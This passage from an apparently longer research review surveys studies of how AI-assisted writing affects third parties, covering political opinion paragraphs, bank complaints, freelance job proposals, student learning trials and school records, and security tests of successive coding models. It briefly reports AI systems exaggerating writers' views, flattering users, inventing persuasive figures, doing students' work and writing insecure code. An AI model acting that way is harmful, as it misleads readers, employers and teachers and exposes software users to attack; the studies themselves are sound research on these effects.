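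*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that, in an early experiment, Goldstein and co-authors found that AI propaganda can be as persuasive as propaganda written by humans. A more recent set of experiments comes closest to testing the problem this report covers, because it measured both what senders preferred and how readers reacted.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write short paragraphs giving their views on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for each person, based on their own paragraph, their bullet points, or only a numerical rating of how strongly they agreed. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the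 time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. Readers judged writers who used AI to be clearer, better informed and more confident, but also more politically extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100). They were also much more likely to think these writers were highly educated, native speakers of English and well paid. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, but they still chose the AI text. Warning writers about the effect did not significantly change how often they edited the text or preferred it. Labels on sycophantic chatbots had similarly failed to change the chatbots' influence.

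The researchers then tried to reduce the exaggeration. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not work. They then had the system generate several paragraphs, predict how extreme each would seem to readers, and choose the one closest in that respect to the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers now preferred the AI's paragraph only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. The new method also made them seem less confident and less clear, qualities they had liked in the earlier version. A company that chose between the two versions by A/B testing users' preferences would have kept the one that misled readers more.

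Two final experiments, with 8,798 new readers, measured trust and persuasion. In one, each reader had 20 pence of real money and could send some of it to the writer. The researchers tripled whatever the reader sent, and the writer could return part of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. In the other, AI paragraphs changed readers' own opinions by 1.41 points more than human ones. Both effects were larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer more. Where it had changed them little, AI paragraphs were not significantly more persuasive and increased trust only slightly.

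Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that the distortion itself drives the effects. I think that is only partly established. The AI changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak, and the measure of distortion includes changes that make a paragraph clearer and more informative, so readers may have been more convinced by better paragraphs. Some of the distortion could also be a correction, since people who are sure of their opinion may still write about it hesitantly. About half the writers who preferred the AI text said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did. However, correction cannot explain why the writers seemed better educated, because the AI did not change their education.

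AI can also make people sound more neutral. In a smaller experiment, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness. Heavy use of AI raised the share of essays that took no side by 68.9%, compared with a group that had no AI. Whether AI makes writing more extreme or more neutral probably depends on the task and on how much the writer tells the model. In both cases, readers get a different impression of what people think than the writers' own words would have given them.

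### Complaints to banks

The reader of a persuasive complaint can lose money by being persuaded. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans submitted to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency that passes complaints on to financial companies. They used a detection program to identify complaints that were probably written with AI. The share of such complaints rose from almost none before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% by March 2024.

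Companies gave some form of relief, such as money or a correction, in 49.3% of complaints that probably used AI and 39.9% of those that probably did not. Because people who use AI may differ from people who do not, the researchers also estimated AI's effect using differences between areas. The share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home both help predict whether a complaint used AI. If these two factors affect a company's decision only through the use of AI, then AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. That assumption is plausible because neither factor predicted relief before ChatGPT, but it cannot be proved.

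In three experiments with 1,010 participants, people said they were more likely to offer compensation for complaints edited with ChatGPT. The edits made real complaints clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants imagined handling the complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer compensation. Editing raised the rating by about 0.3 points in the first two experiments and by 0.17 in the third, where the edited and original complaints were the same length.

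It is hard to say whether this harms anyone. If the company had been rejecting valid complaints because they were badly written, AI helped it make better decisions. If better writing won money for complaints that did not deserve it, this harmed the company and perhaps its other customers. Both versions contained the same facts, so the experiments show that presentation affected decisions, but not which version led to the right one. Shin and colleagues found that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to succeed, and they see AI as an equaliser.

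People who complain honestly without AI may also be harmed. The study does not show that their chances of getting relief fell after ChatGPT came out, and relief for one person does not necessarily leave less for others. But the researchers still suggested that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, however well they are written.

### Job applications

Job applicants compete with one another, so a cover letter that helps one can hurt the rest. Economists call a letter a signal if employers can learn something from it about the applicant that they cannot see directly. The signal works as long as good applicants find it easier to write a good letter, or have more reason to make the effort. If a chatbot can write a good letter for anybody, employers may no longer learn much from one.

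In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small coding jobs and workers apply with a short proposal and a price. Employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they value any information beyond the price, according to Galdin in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before AI was in wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

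After AI tools spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would finish the job. The website had added its own proposal-writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had put in less effort.

These changes do not show who lost. AI may also have changed how fast people code and which jobs employers post. To isolate the effect of the letters, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data collected before AI was common. They estimated each worker's ability and costs, then simulated a market where employers could see prices and profiles but learned nothing from proposals.

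In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, and employers can learn very little about ability from a worker's profile, so without proposals able workers struggle to show that they are worth the price. Wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers, who read the proposals, were less than 1% better off because lower wages made up for hiring less able people. Most of the harm fell on able workers, including those who wrote their own proposals.

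That result comes from a simulation of an extreme case in which proposals carry no information. Real letters probably still carry some. The result also depends on this market, where many workers compete for each job and employers benefit from lower prices. An employer who hires a nurse or an engineer based on a letter might lose much more.

This damage accumulates across many letters. Each one makes the others slightly less informative, so the harm it does is small and spread over people the sender will never meet.

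Two other studies differ on how much AI helps applicants. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to the same website's writing tool increased applicants' chances of a callback. *Labor market signals* (2026, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics) found that AI improved letters but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by humans. That would help honest applicants who write well, if recruiters can tell which letters are theirs.

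Both studies found that weaker writers gained most from AI. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make applicants harder to tell apart under some conditions and reveal skill more clearly under others. If skilled people gained more from AI, employers would find it easier to pick them out. The evidence so far on cover letters suggests that AI makes applicants harder to tell apart, but it comes from tools that mostly polish text. The effect could be different for work where the applicant's own knowledge matters more.

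### When persuasion harms the reader

A true and well-argued letter benefits its reader. If a resident's letter persuades a council to repair a dangerous junction, the official who reads it makes a better decision, and is better off the more convincing the letter is, so c is negative in the notation used earlier. A deceptive email harms its reader whenever it succeeds, because the sender gains only if the reader loses. None of the experiments above tested such emails. Their results fall between these two cases, because a ten-point change in someone's opinion could be good or bad for that person.

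The people who donated to Save the Children, for example, had less money afterwards, but it is hard to say that the AI harmed them if it told them the truth about what the charity does. It did harm them if it invented figures, even if they never found out and were happy to have given.

The harm from an AI-written letter also depends on what the reader would have received without AI, which might have been a misleading letter from a person or no letter at all. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones. Replacing a human campaigner with one of the more accurate models would leave voters better informed.

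Both Hackenburg studies checked the accuracy of claims, which is one way to tell good persuasion from bad. This method works well for large numbers of messages because another model can do most of the checking. It misses arguments that mislead with true facts, for example by leaving out the most important fact. It also doesn't detect the harm in the job letters, which is that employers can no longer tell applicants apart, whether or not the applicants lied.

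Researchers can also measure the quality of the decision that the reader makes. This requires a question with a right answer or an outcome they can observe later, such as whether a freelancer finished the job. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions with right answers and compared advisers who argued for true answers with advisers who argued for false ones. People were more easily persuaded of the truth, but this advantage was clearest when the adviser was human. Participants also rated AI advisers who had helped them as more reliable and less deceptive than those who had not. Ratings were informative in this study, unlike in the political conversations. This may be because people can judge an adviser's record on questions with clear answers more easily than the claims in an argument about immigration.

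Many messages have no right answer, such as an appeal for a donation or a letter asking a partner for another chance. For these, the best measure may be regret after debriefing. Researchers would tell readers which claims were false and that an AI had helped to write the message, then ask whether they would still have agreed. The follow-up survey in the 2026 persuasion experiments instead asked people for their opinions again and offered them a second £1 to donate. This measures whether the effect lasted, but it could also last in people who were misled and never found out.

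Regret is an imperfect measure of harm as well. Some people will say they regret a decision because they dislike AI, even if every claim in the message was true. Researchers also need to know who received the message, which is easy in an experiment. In ordinary use, the sender often knows, but the chatbot company usually does not.

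## Studies of academic work produced without learning

The people who later rely on a student's essay are harder to trace than the teacher who marks it, because they see only a grade or a degree.

A student who hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote may get a good mark and learn little. This harms the student later, in exams or at work, where the knowledge would have helped. It also harms employers, clients and patients who rely on the student's qualification as evidence of ability. Classmates who wrote their own essays may rank lower. The teacher spends time correcting the chatbot's mistakes and doesn't find out what the class has misunderstood.

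Employers and clients are harmed only if students learn less and their marks do not reflect it. Randomised trials can show whether students learn less, and school records can show whether their marks reflect it.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. The trial involved nearly 1,000 mathematics students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

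The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes an experiment that assigned whole classes to practice with only their notes and textbook, with GPT Base, or with GPT Tutor. GPT Base was a ChatGPT-like interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Tutor used the same model, but its instructions contained the correct solution and students' common mistakes and told it to give hints instead of answers. The paper reports marks on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below for the chatbot groups are the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect.

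| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 (+48%) | 0.267 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 (+127%) | 0.317 (no significant change) |

The practice and exam marks both counted towards students' grades. If they counted equally, the average student with GPT Base would have got 0.34 overall, compared with 0.30 for the average student without AI, despite knowing less. The exam would have to make up about 72% of the grade before using GPT Base lowered the average student's overall mark. Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students in practice, but not in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought that the weaker students were catching up.

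Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot, as a crutch, and the students' most common message was a request for the answer. Students could also have learned wrong methods from the chatbot, which was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. But its mistakes in reasoning on a practice problem did not significantly lower students' marks on the matching exam problem. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would raise practice marks further and give students even less reason to work a problem out.

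The exam followed the practice in the same session, so the trial measured what students had learned in about an hour, not what they knew months later. Marks varied widely between students, so the 17% drop is a modest effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested adults extending a skill they already had. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. In the study, 52 programmers did two small tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

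According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant. All 26 people with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. A manager who looked only at the finished code would therefore have preferred the group that understood it less. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill programmers need to catch flaws in AI-written code before customers run into them.

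The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Twelve relied on it to write or repair their code and averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or worked out the concepts themselves, and averaged 65% or more. People chose their own approach, so the higher-scoring group may have attracted more curious or careful people. The researchers also paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, so participants had little reason to learn anything, much like students who want only the mark.

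### Trials that found gains

The evidence is mixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, a borderline statistically significant difference.

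Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which accounts for an estimated 17 to 22% of the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

Contractor and Reyes then compared their result with 14 other randomised trials that tested students without AI and had a control group that was never given it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The Turkish trial, one of the 14, is unusual in finding a loss with GPT Base. Four of the trials had medical or dental students, whose future patients depend on what they learn. Three of these found gains of 0.40 to 0.67 standard deviations and one found no difference, but none of the four had more than 187 participants.

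All of these trials tested students without AI, so the type of test can't explain why some found gains and others losses. It does explain why students so often do better on the aided work than on the test. In one of the 14 trials, at the Technical University of Munich, students with AI did better on a programming exercise but learned no more than the control group. The same happened in a university course on mathematical proof. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 75 students who got early access to AI support scored 2.56 points higher on homework than 78 who got it later. On a midterm without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the later group 71.52, a difference that was not significant.

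The design of the tool explains part of the variation. Contractor and Reyes found six trials that steered some learners away from asking for answers and let others use the same tool freely. In four of them, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, on programming and Esperanto, it made no clear difference. Teachers in Sierra Leone used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and their classes gained 0.26 standard deviations.

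Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no overall effect on learning in two laboratory experiments, but found evidence that the effect depended on how students used the model. At Middlebury, 61% of those who used ChatGPT used it only for explanations, feedback and similar help, 9% only had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The 9% got much better marks than the control group for their first essay, by 1.50 standard deviations, though this figure is very rough because the group was only a handful of people. A week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the control group's.

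The fixed time limit is probably another reason. Everybody at Middlebury had the same 35 minutes, so students who spent less time writing spent more time reading. Students at home can use the time they save to stop working early.

Some gains also depend on what the researchers compared the tool with. The public broadcaster KQED described a trial with fewer than 200 Harvard physics students, who learned more than twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from their usual class, and in less time. The result does not show how the students would have done with an ordinary chatbot.

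### What students thought they had learned

None of these researchers reported thumbs-up ratings. The closest substitute is participants' beliefs about their own learning, because a student who feels well taught will probably rate the chatbot highly.

| Tool and task | Result on the test without AI | What participants believed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, mathematics | 17% lower | They had not learned less or done worse |
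| GPT Tutor, mathematics | No significant change | They had done significantly better |
| GPT-4o assistant, programming | 50%, against 67% without AI | They had learned less than the group without AI believed |
| ChatGPT, essay | 7.2 points higher | They knew about as much as the control group |

Only the programmers' beliefs matched their results, but the difference between the two groups appears only in their averages, which no individual programmer could see. Both groups reported high enjoyment. Middlebury students with ChatGPT made the opposite mistake, learning more without feeling that they had. Ratings based on such beliefs would miss harms and undervalue good teaching.

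Taking a supervised test may correct these beliefs, but chatbots ask for ratings long before any such test. At the end of the Middlebury trial, students estimated how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second test. Those who had worked without AI guessed 25.5 points, while those who had had access to it guessed 3.0, close to the actual 3.9.

Surveys ask students the same question without testing them. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 74.7% of university students reported that AI had improved their assignment grades, but only 61.4% reported better exam grades. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), nearly four in five humanities and social science students thought generative AI had improved their academic performance. Many of these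 students may be right about their grades, but the gap between assignments and exams in the first survey suggests that some of them know the improvement depends on having the chatbot.

### Thirty months of school records

Trials last hours or weeks, far less than the years a qualification takes. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used the records of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education authority asked students when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then. The researchers compared how each user's marks changed after first using it with the marks of students who never used it.

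Before they started, the users had almost the same marks as the others. Six to ten months afterwards, their homework marks were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Entrance exams cover several years of material, and the loss on them took about two years to reach its full size, 24% for high school and 18% for university.

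About 81% of the users seemed to be having AI do their homework. They finished faster than the fastest students without AI and scored about as well as a chatbot would. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results to them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

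Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so something else may have caused their marks to fall. For example, a student who loses interest in school may start using AI and stop studying at the same time. The researchers respond that such large drops are otherwise very rare, and found only five students without AI whose marks fell by more than 20% within six months. This does not rule out a cause that arrives together with the chatbot, such as a new phone that also has games on it. The dates when students started using AI also come from their memories, although their marks show no decline before those dates.

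The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Strömberg and colleagues call it comparable to the Turkish one because both are close to 20% of the average mark. In standard deviations, however, the loss on the monthly exams was 1.4, or about half that when measured against the spread within a single subject, while the Turkish loss was 0.2. An average student who fell by 1.4 standard deviations would end up behind about 92% of the students whose marks had not changed. The two-year figures for the entrance exams are even weaker evidence, since few students had used AI for that long. A simple comparison of all users with non-users gives a gap of 5 to 6% on those exams.

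The Chinese records also allow a direct test of harm to classmates. The loss was similar, about 23%, on exams that were the same across the whole county, so it does not seem to depend on teachers making exams easier as marks fell. Students who never used AI did not do significantly worse when more of their class used it, which suggests that users with more free time did not distract them from learning. But their homework marks now looked poor beside those of classmates who had learned less.

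*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. To separate AI's effect from other causes, it compared supervised with unsupervised work, and problems that AI could do easily with those it could not. Poorer teaching or weaker students would probably have affected supervised and unsupervised work alike. The paper concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. It has not yet been peer reviewed, according to FutureEd, an education research organisation.

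A university could run the same check by comparing coursework grades with supervised exam grades before and after November 2022. A wider gap could also reflect other changes, since many universities were tightening exam rules at about that time after relaxing them during the pandemic, and teachers who suspected AI use changed their assignments. To help separate these effects, the university could compare courses whose assignments a chatbot does well with courses whose assignments it does badly.

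### What a grade tells an employer

A mark can lose information even if students learn as much as before. Suppose that a student does a share 1 − d of an assignment and a chatbot does the remaining share d. A simple model of the mark is

m = (1 − d)·s + d·q + e

where s is the student's skill, q is the quality of the chatbot's work and e is luck. If skill has a standard deviation of 1 and luck of 0.5, the correlation between mark and skill is 0.89 when d is zero. It falls to 0.71 when every student hands over half the work and to 0.20 when they hand over 90%. If some students hand over more than others, the mark also rewards them for doing so, provided that the chatbot writes better than they do. These figures are invented, but the narrower spread of practice marks in Turkey is what the model predicts.

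Employers may not mind that a graduate learned little from coursework if the graduate will have the same chatbot at work. This argument is strongest for routine tasks that the chatbot does reliably, and weaker where somebody has to notice its mistakes, as the programmers in the Anthropic study would have had to do. Even for routine tasks, if the chatbot does all the coursework, every applicant gets the same mark and employers can't tell who would use it well. Tailored job proposals on Freelancer.com lost information about applicants in the same way.

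Supervised exams can restore some of the link between students' work and their skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision, from 2018 to 2025, and matched them to the entrants of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants. Yao argues that people who produce the same work with AI can differ in skill, and that the contests' qualifying rounds admit those who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it instead of practising. The evidence is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, and elite programmers are not typical students.

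A ban on AI is much less effective when nobody enforces it. In a pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, about 35% of the people in the group told not to use AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did.

### An update that gives away more answers

The Turkish trial comes close to testing what happens when a company updates its chatbot to give full answers more readily, because GPT Tutor and GPT Base were the same model with different instructions. Exam marks were 0.05 lower with GPT Base. Practice marks were lower too, because GPT Base was often wrong and GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions. A teacher would have noticed the lower practice marks. But with a newer model that gets school problems right, homework marks would probably go up, as they did in China.

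Approval would probably rise as well, since a student with a deadline tends to prefer an answer to a hint, but these trials did not measure that. In the table, the exam times come from the Chinese records and the others are rough judgements.

| What changes | Direction | How soon | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and return visits | Probably up | Days | The chatbot company |
| Time spent on homework | Down | Weeks | The school or its homework platform |
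| Homework marks | Up | Weeks | Teachers |
| Regular exam marks | Down | Up to six months | The school and the local education authority |
| Entrance exam marks | Down | Up to two years | The exam authority, high schools and universities |
| Performance at work | Down, where the job needs the skill | Years | Employers, clients and patients |

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions such as ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. This is only mildly reassuring, because those versions differ mainly in ability, and a chatbot can become more willing to do a student's homework without becoming more capable.

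The exam results would also mix the students affected by the update with many others. If 30% of students use the chatbot, and the update leads one in ten of them to ask for answers instead of explanations, it affects the learning of 3% of students. If each of them loses 0.2 standard deviations, as in Turkey, the average falls by 0.006 standard deviations. To have a good chance of detecting that by comparing two successive years, an exam authority would need about 440,000 students in each year and two exams of almost exactly equal difficulty. If the loss is instead 1.4 standard deviations, the Chinese estimate, about 9,000 students a year would be enough.

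## Security and citation tests repeated on successive model versions

An exam authority would need so many students because an update's effect on their marks is mixed with the effects of everything else that changed that year. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the chatbot itself. They give the old and new versions the same tasks, score the answers on something that matters to a third party, and compare the scores. Hackenburg and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that a newer GPT-4o made fewer accurate claims than an older one. Most such work tests code and references, because a computer can check both.

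### One program, two tests

Two of the main studies use *CWEval* (2025), a set of 119 short programming tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The tasks cover 31 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. In each task the model gets a partly written file and a comment that describes what the missing function should do. The function needs to be secure, for example because it unpacks an archive that could come from an attacker, but the comment doesn't mention security. Automated tests then run the finished program on ordinary inputs, to check that it works, and on an input crafted to exploit the flaw. *CWEval* also includes two solutions to every task, one that works but is vulnerable to the attack and one that passes both tests, so a secure answer always exists.

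De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum ran these tasks on 32 models from seven families for *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026). Google's and OpenAI's models are proprietary, while the other five families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax) are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The researchers tested three successive flagship versions from each family and any smaller, cheaper models released alongside them. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, 380,800 in total, because a model answers the same request differently each time.

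The researchers had to reuse the CWEval designers' results for the four oldest proprietary models. This was partly because Google no longer offers Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, and outsiders can't test a proprietary model after the company withdraws it.

### Two ways to count insecure code

F is the share of programs that work, and S is the share that work and also withstand the attack. The functionality-security gap is F − S, the share of all programs that work but are insecure. The insecure share of working code is (F − S)/F. A model update can improve either the gap or the insecure share of working code while worsening the other.

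Suppose one version of a chatbot writes 60 working programs in 100 attempts, of which 40 are secure, and the next version writes 80, of which 58 are secure. Users see only the rise in working programs. The insecure share of working code falls from 33% to 27.5%, but the number of insecure working programs rises from 20 to 22.

Whether third parties are better off depends on what programmers do when a program fails. If they keep asking until they get one that works, the share of working programs that are insecure matters, and 1,000 finished programs would contain about 275 insecure ones instead of 333. That benefit disappears if the better chatbot leads people to write 21% more programs. If programmers instead abandon the tasks that the chatbot can't do, the total number of insecure programs matters, as in the experiment where Copilot doubled the number of developers who finished the Gmail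 program.

### How the gap changed between versions

In every family, the newest flagship wrote secure, working programs more often than the first one. No family closed the gap, which in the newest flagships ranged from 13% of programs for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table gives the change in the gap, in percentage points, when the model has one attempt. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and a dagger marks a statistically significant change. The last column is the difference between the other two, and de Moura and colleagues did not test its significance.

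| Family and flagships | First to middle | First to newest | Middle to newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5† | −17.5† | +3.0 |
| Google: Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −6.5† | −2.7 | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek: V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4† | −8.3 |
| MiniMax: M2.1, M2.5, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6† | −6.6 |
| Qwen: 3, 3 Coder, 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0† | −5.5 |
| Z.ai: GLM 4.5, 4.7, 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6† | −3.2 |
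| Moonshot: Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7† | −4.2 |

The results for Google's flagship models are close to the invented example. The share of their programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to about 66%. The gap between these two shares barely changed, but the insecure share of working code fell from roughly 44% to 30%.

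The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to install an update. In both proprietary families, the gap was slightly wider in the newest flagship than in the one before it, though these differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's newest flagship wrote more working programs than GPT-5 but wrote secure ones about as often, so most of the additional working programs were probably insecure.

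OpenAI's cheaper models regressed more clearly. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses where models did worst. The published figures imply that its gap grew from about 12 points to about 19. A developer who upgraded from GPT-5 mini to Luna would have exposed customers to more risk, with nothing in the version number to indicate it.

In 22 comparisons between a cheaper, compact model and its flagship, de Moura and colleagues found no significant difference in 13 and a wider gap for the compact model in eight. In the remaining comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on a single attempt.

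The researchers also estimated how often at least one of 50 attempts would be both working and secure. By this measure, the middle flagships of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had regressed, with gaps 4 to 7 points wider than their predecessors', but the newest versions recovered. Testing a single attempt is closer to what most programmers do, but it showed no such regression, so a company that used only this measure could miss one.

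### Flaws that newer models reintroduced

An average can improve while one kind of flaw gets worse. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues ran the CWEval tasks on four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama, with ten attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of working code that was insecure for some of the weaknesses they report.

| Weakness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
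|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log injection (an attacker can forge log entries) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Response splitting (an attacker can alter a web server's reply) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Integer overflow (a number becomes too large for its storage) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
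| Out-of-bounds read (the program reads memory that it shouldn't) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Inefficient search pattern (an attacker can tie up the computer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 75 |

Code from the newer models stopped exposing website visitors to cross-site scripting but started reading memory out of bounds. Cannavale and colleagues attribute the memory errors to the newer models' attempts at low-level optimisation in C and C++, whereas older models wrote simple, conservative programs.

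The Bochum study also found that OpenAI's newest models failed more often on out-of-bounds reads than its first ones, which never failed. Cannavale and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning (the working some models do before they answer), but GPT-5.6 Sol regressed with reasoning on. On integer overflow, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never failed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more often than any of the other newest models.

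In one case de Moura and colleagues traced the cause by reading the programs. For a task that involved searching a text, the earlier flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search. The newest ones write code that treats the user's search term as a regular expression, a formula that can describe complicated patterns. An attacker can enter a regular expression that keeps the computer busy for a very long time. A programmer trying out the function might well prefer the more flexible search.

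These figures for single weaknesses are uncertain because several come from only one or two tasks. A jump from 0 to 100% may mean only that newer models write one function differently, and GPT-4o's brief failure on integer overflow seems to be an example. Cannavale and colleagues also report GPT-5.2's rate for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files elsewhere on the computer, as 18% in one place and 0% in another. The rise in out-of-bounds reads is more credible because it appeared in two companies' models and in both studies.

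The two weaknesses that nearly every model leaves in its code are easy to fix. The program only has to remove line breaks from user input before writing it to a log or a web header. GPT-5 did this for headers in more than half of its working programs, and its successor did it less often. Models therefore seem able to write the secure version but rarely do so without being asked.

### Why other studies found less progress

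The title *Smarter, but Not Safer* overstates the paper's results. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in proprietary models marginal, at about 5 points, but that is roughly the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o alone. Over all four versions, the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude Sonnet. Llama's gap did not change significantly, and the researchers concluded that open-weight models were stagnating. All five of the other open-weight families in the Bochum study improved, so the stagnation is probably specific to Llama.

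Veracode, which sells software security testing and benefits when customers believe that AI-written code needs it, claims that there has been almost no improvement. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, against 55% in its first report, and its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) describes this as a stall. Veracode's test also leaves little room for the average to change. Half of the 80 tasks involve log injection or cross-site scripting, which models have handled securely only 12% and 15% of the time. The other half involve database queries and encryption, where they have passed 83% and 87% of the time. A model that gets the second half right and the first half wrong scores 50%, and six of the 11 models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%.

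Veracode's method is also weaker than CWEval's because its scanner reads the code without running it, and nobody systematically checks whether the code works. Veracode did inspect a small sample by hand and found that secure but useless programs were extremely rare. Each round averages the results of whichever models Veracode chose to test, so the average does not show what happens when a customer upgrades from one version to the next.

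On OpenAI's models, however, Veracode and the Bochum researchers broadly agree. Veracode (2025) found a marked improvement in the GPT-5 reasoning models while most other companies' models stagnated, and the Bochum researchers also found OpenAI's largest gain with GPT-5. Neither found a gain after that. The best model in Veracode's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of tasks, four percentage points less than GPT-5 Mini had a year earlier.

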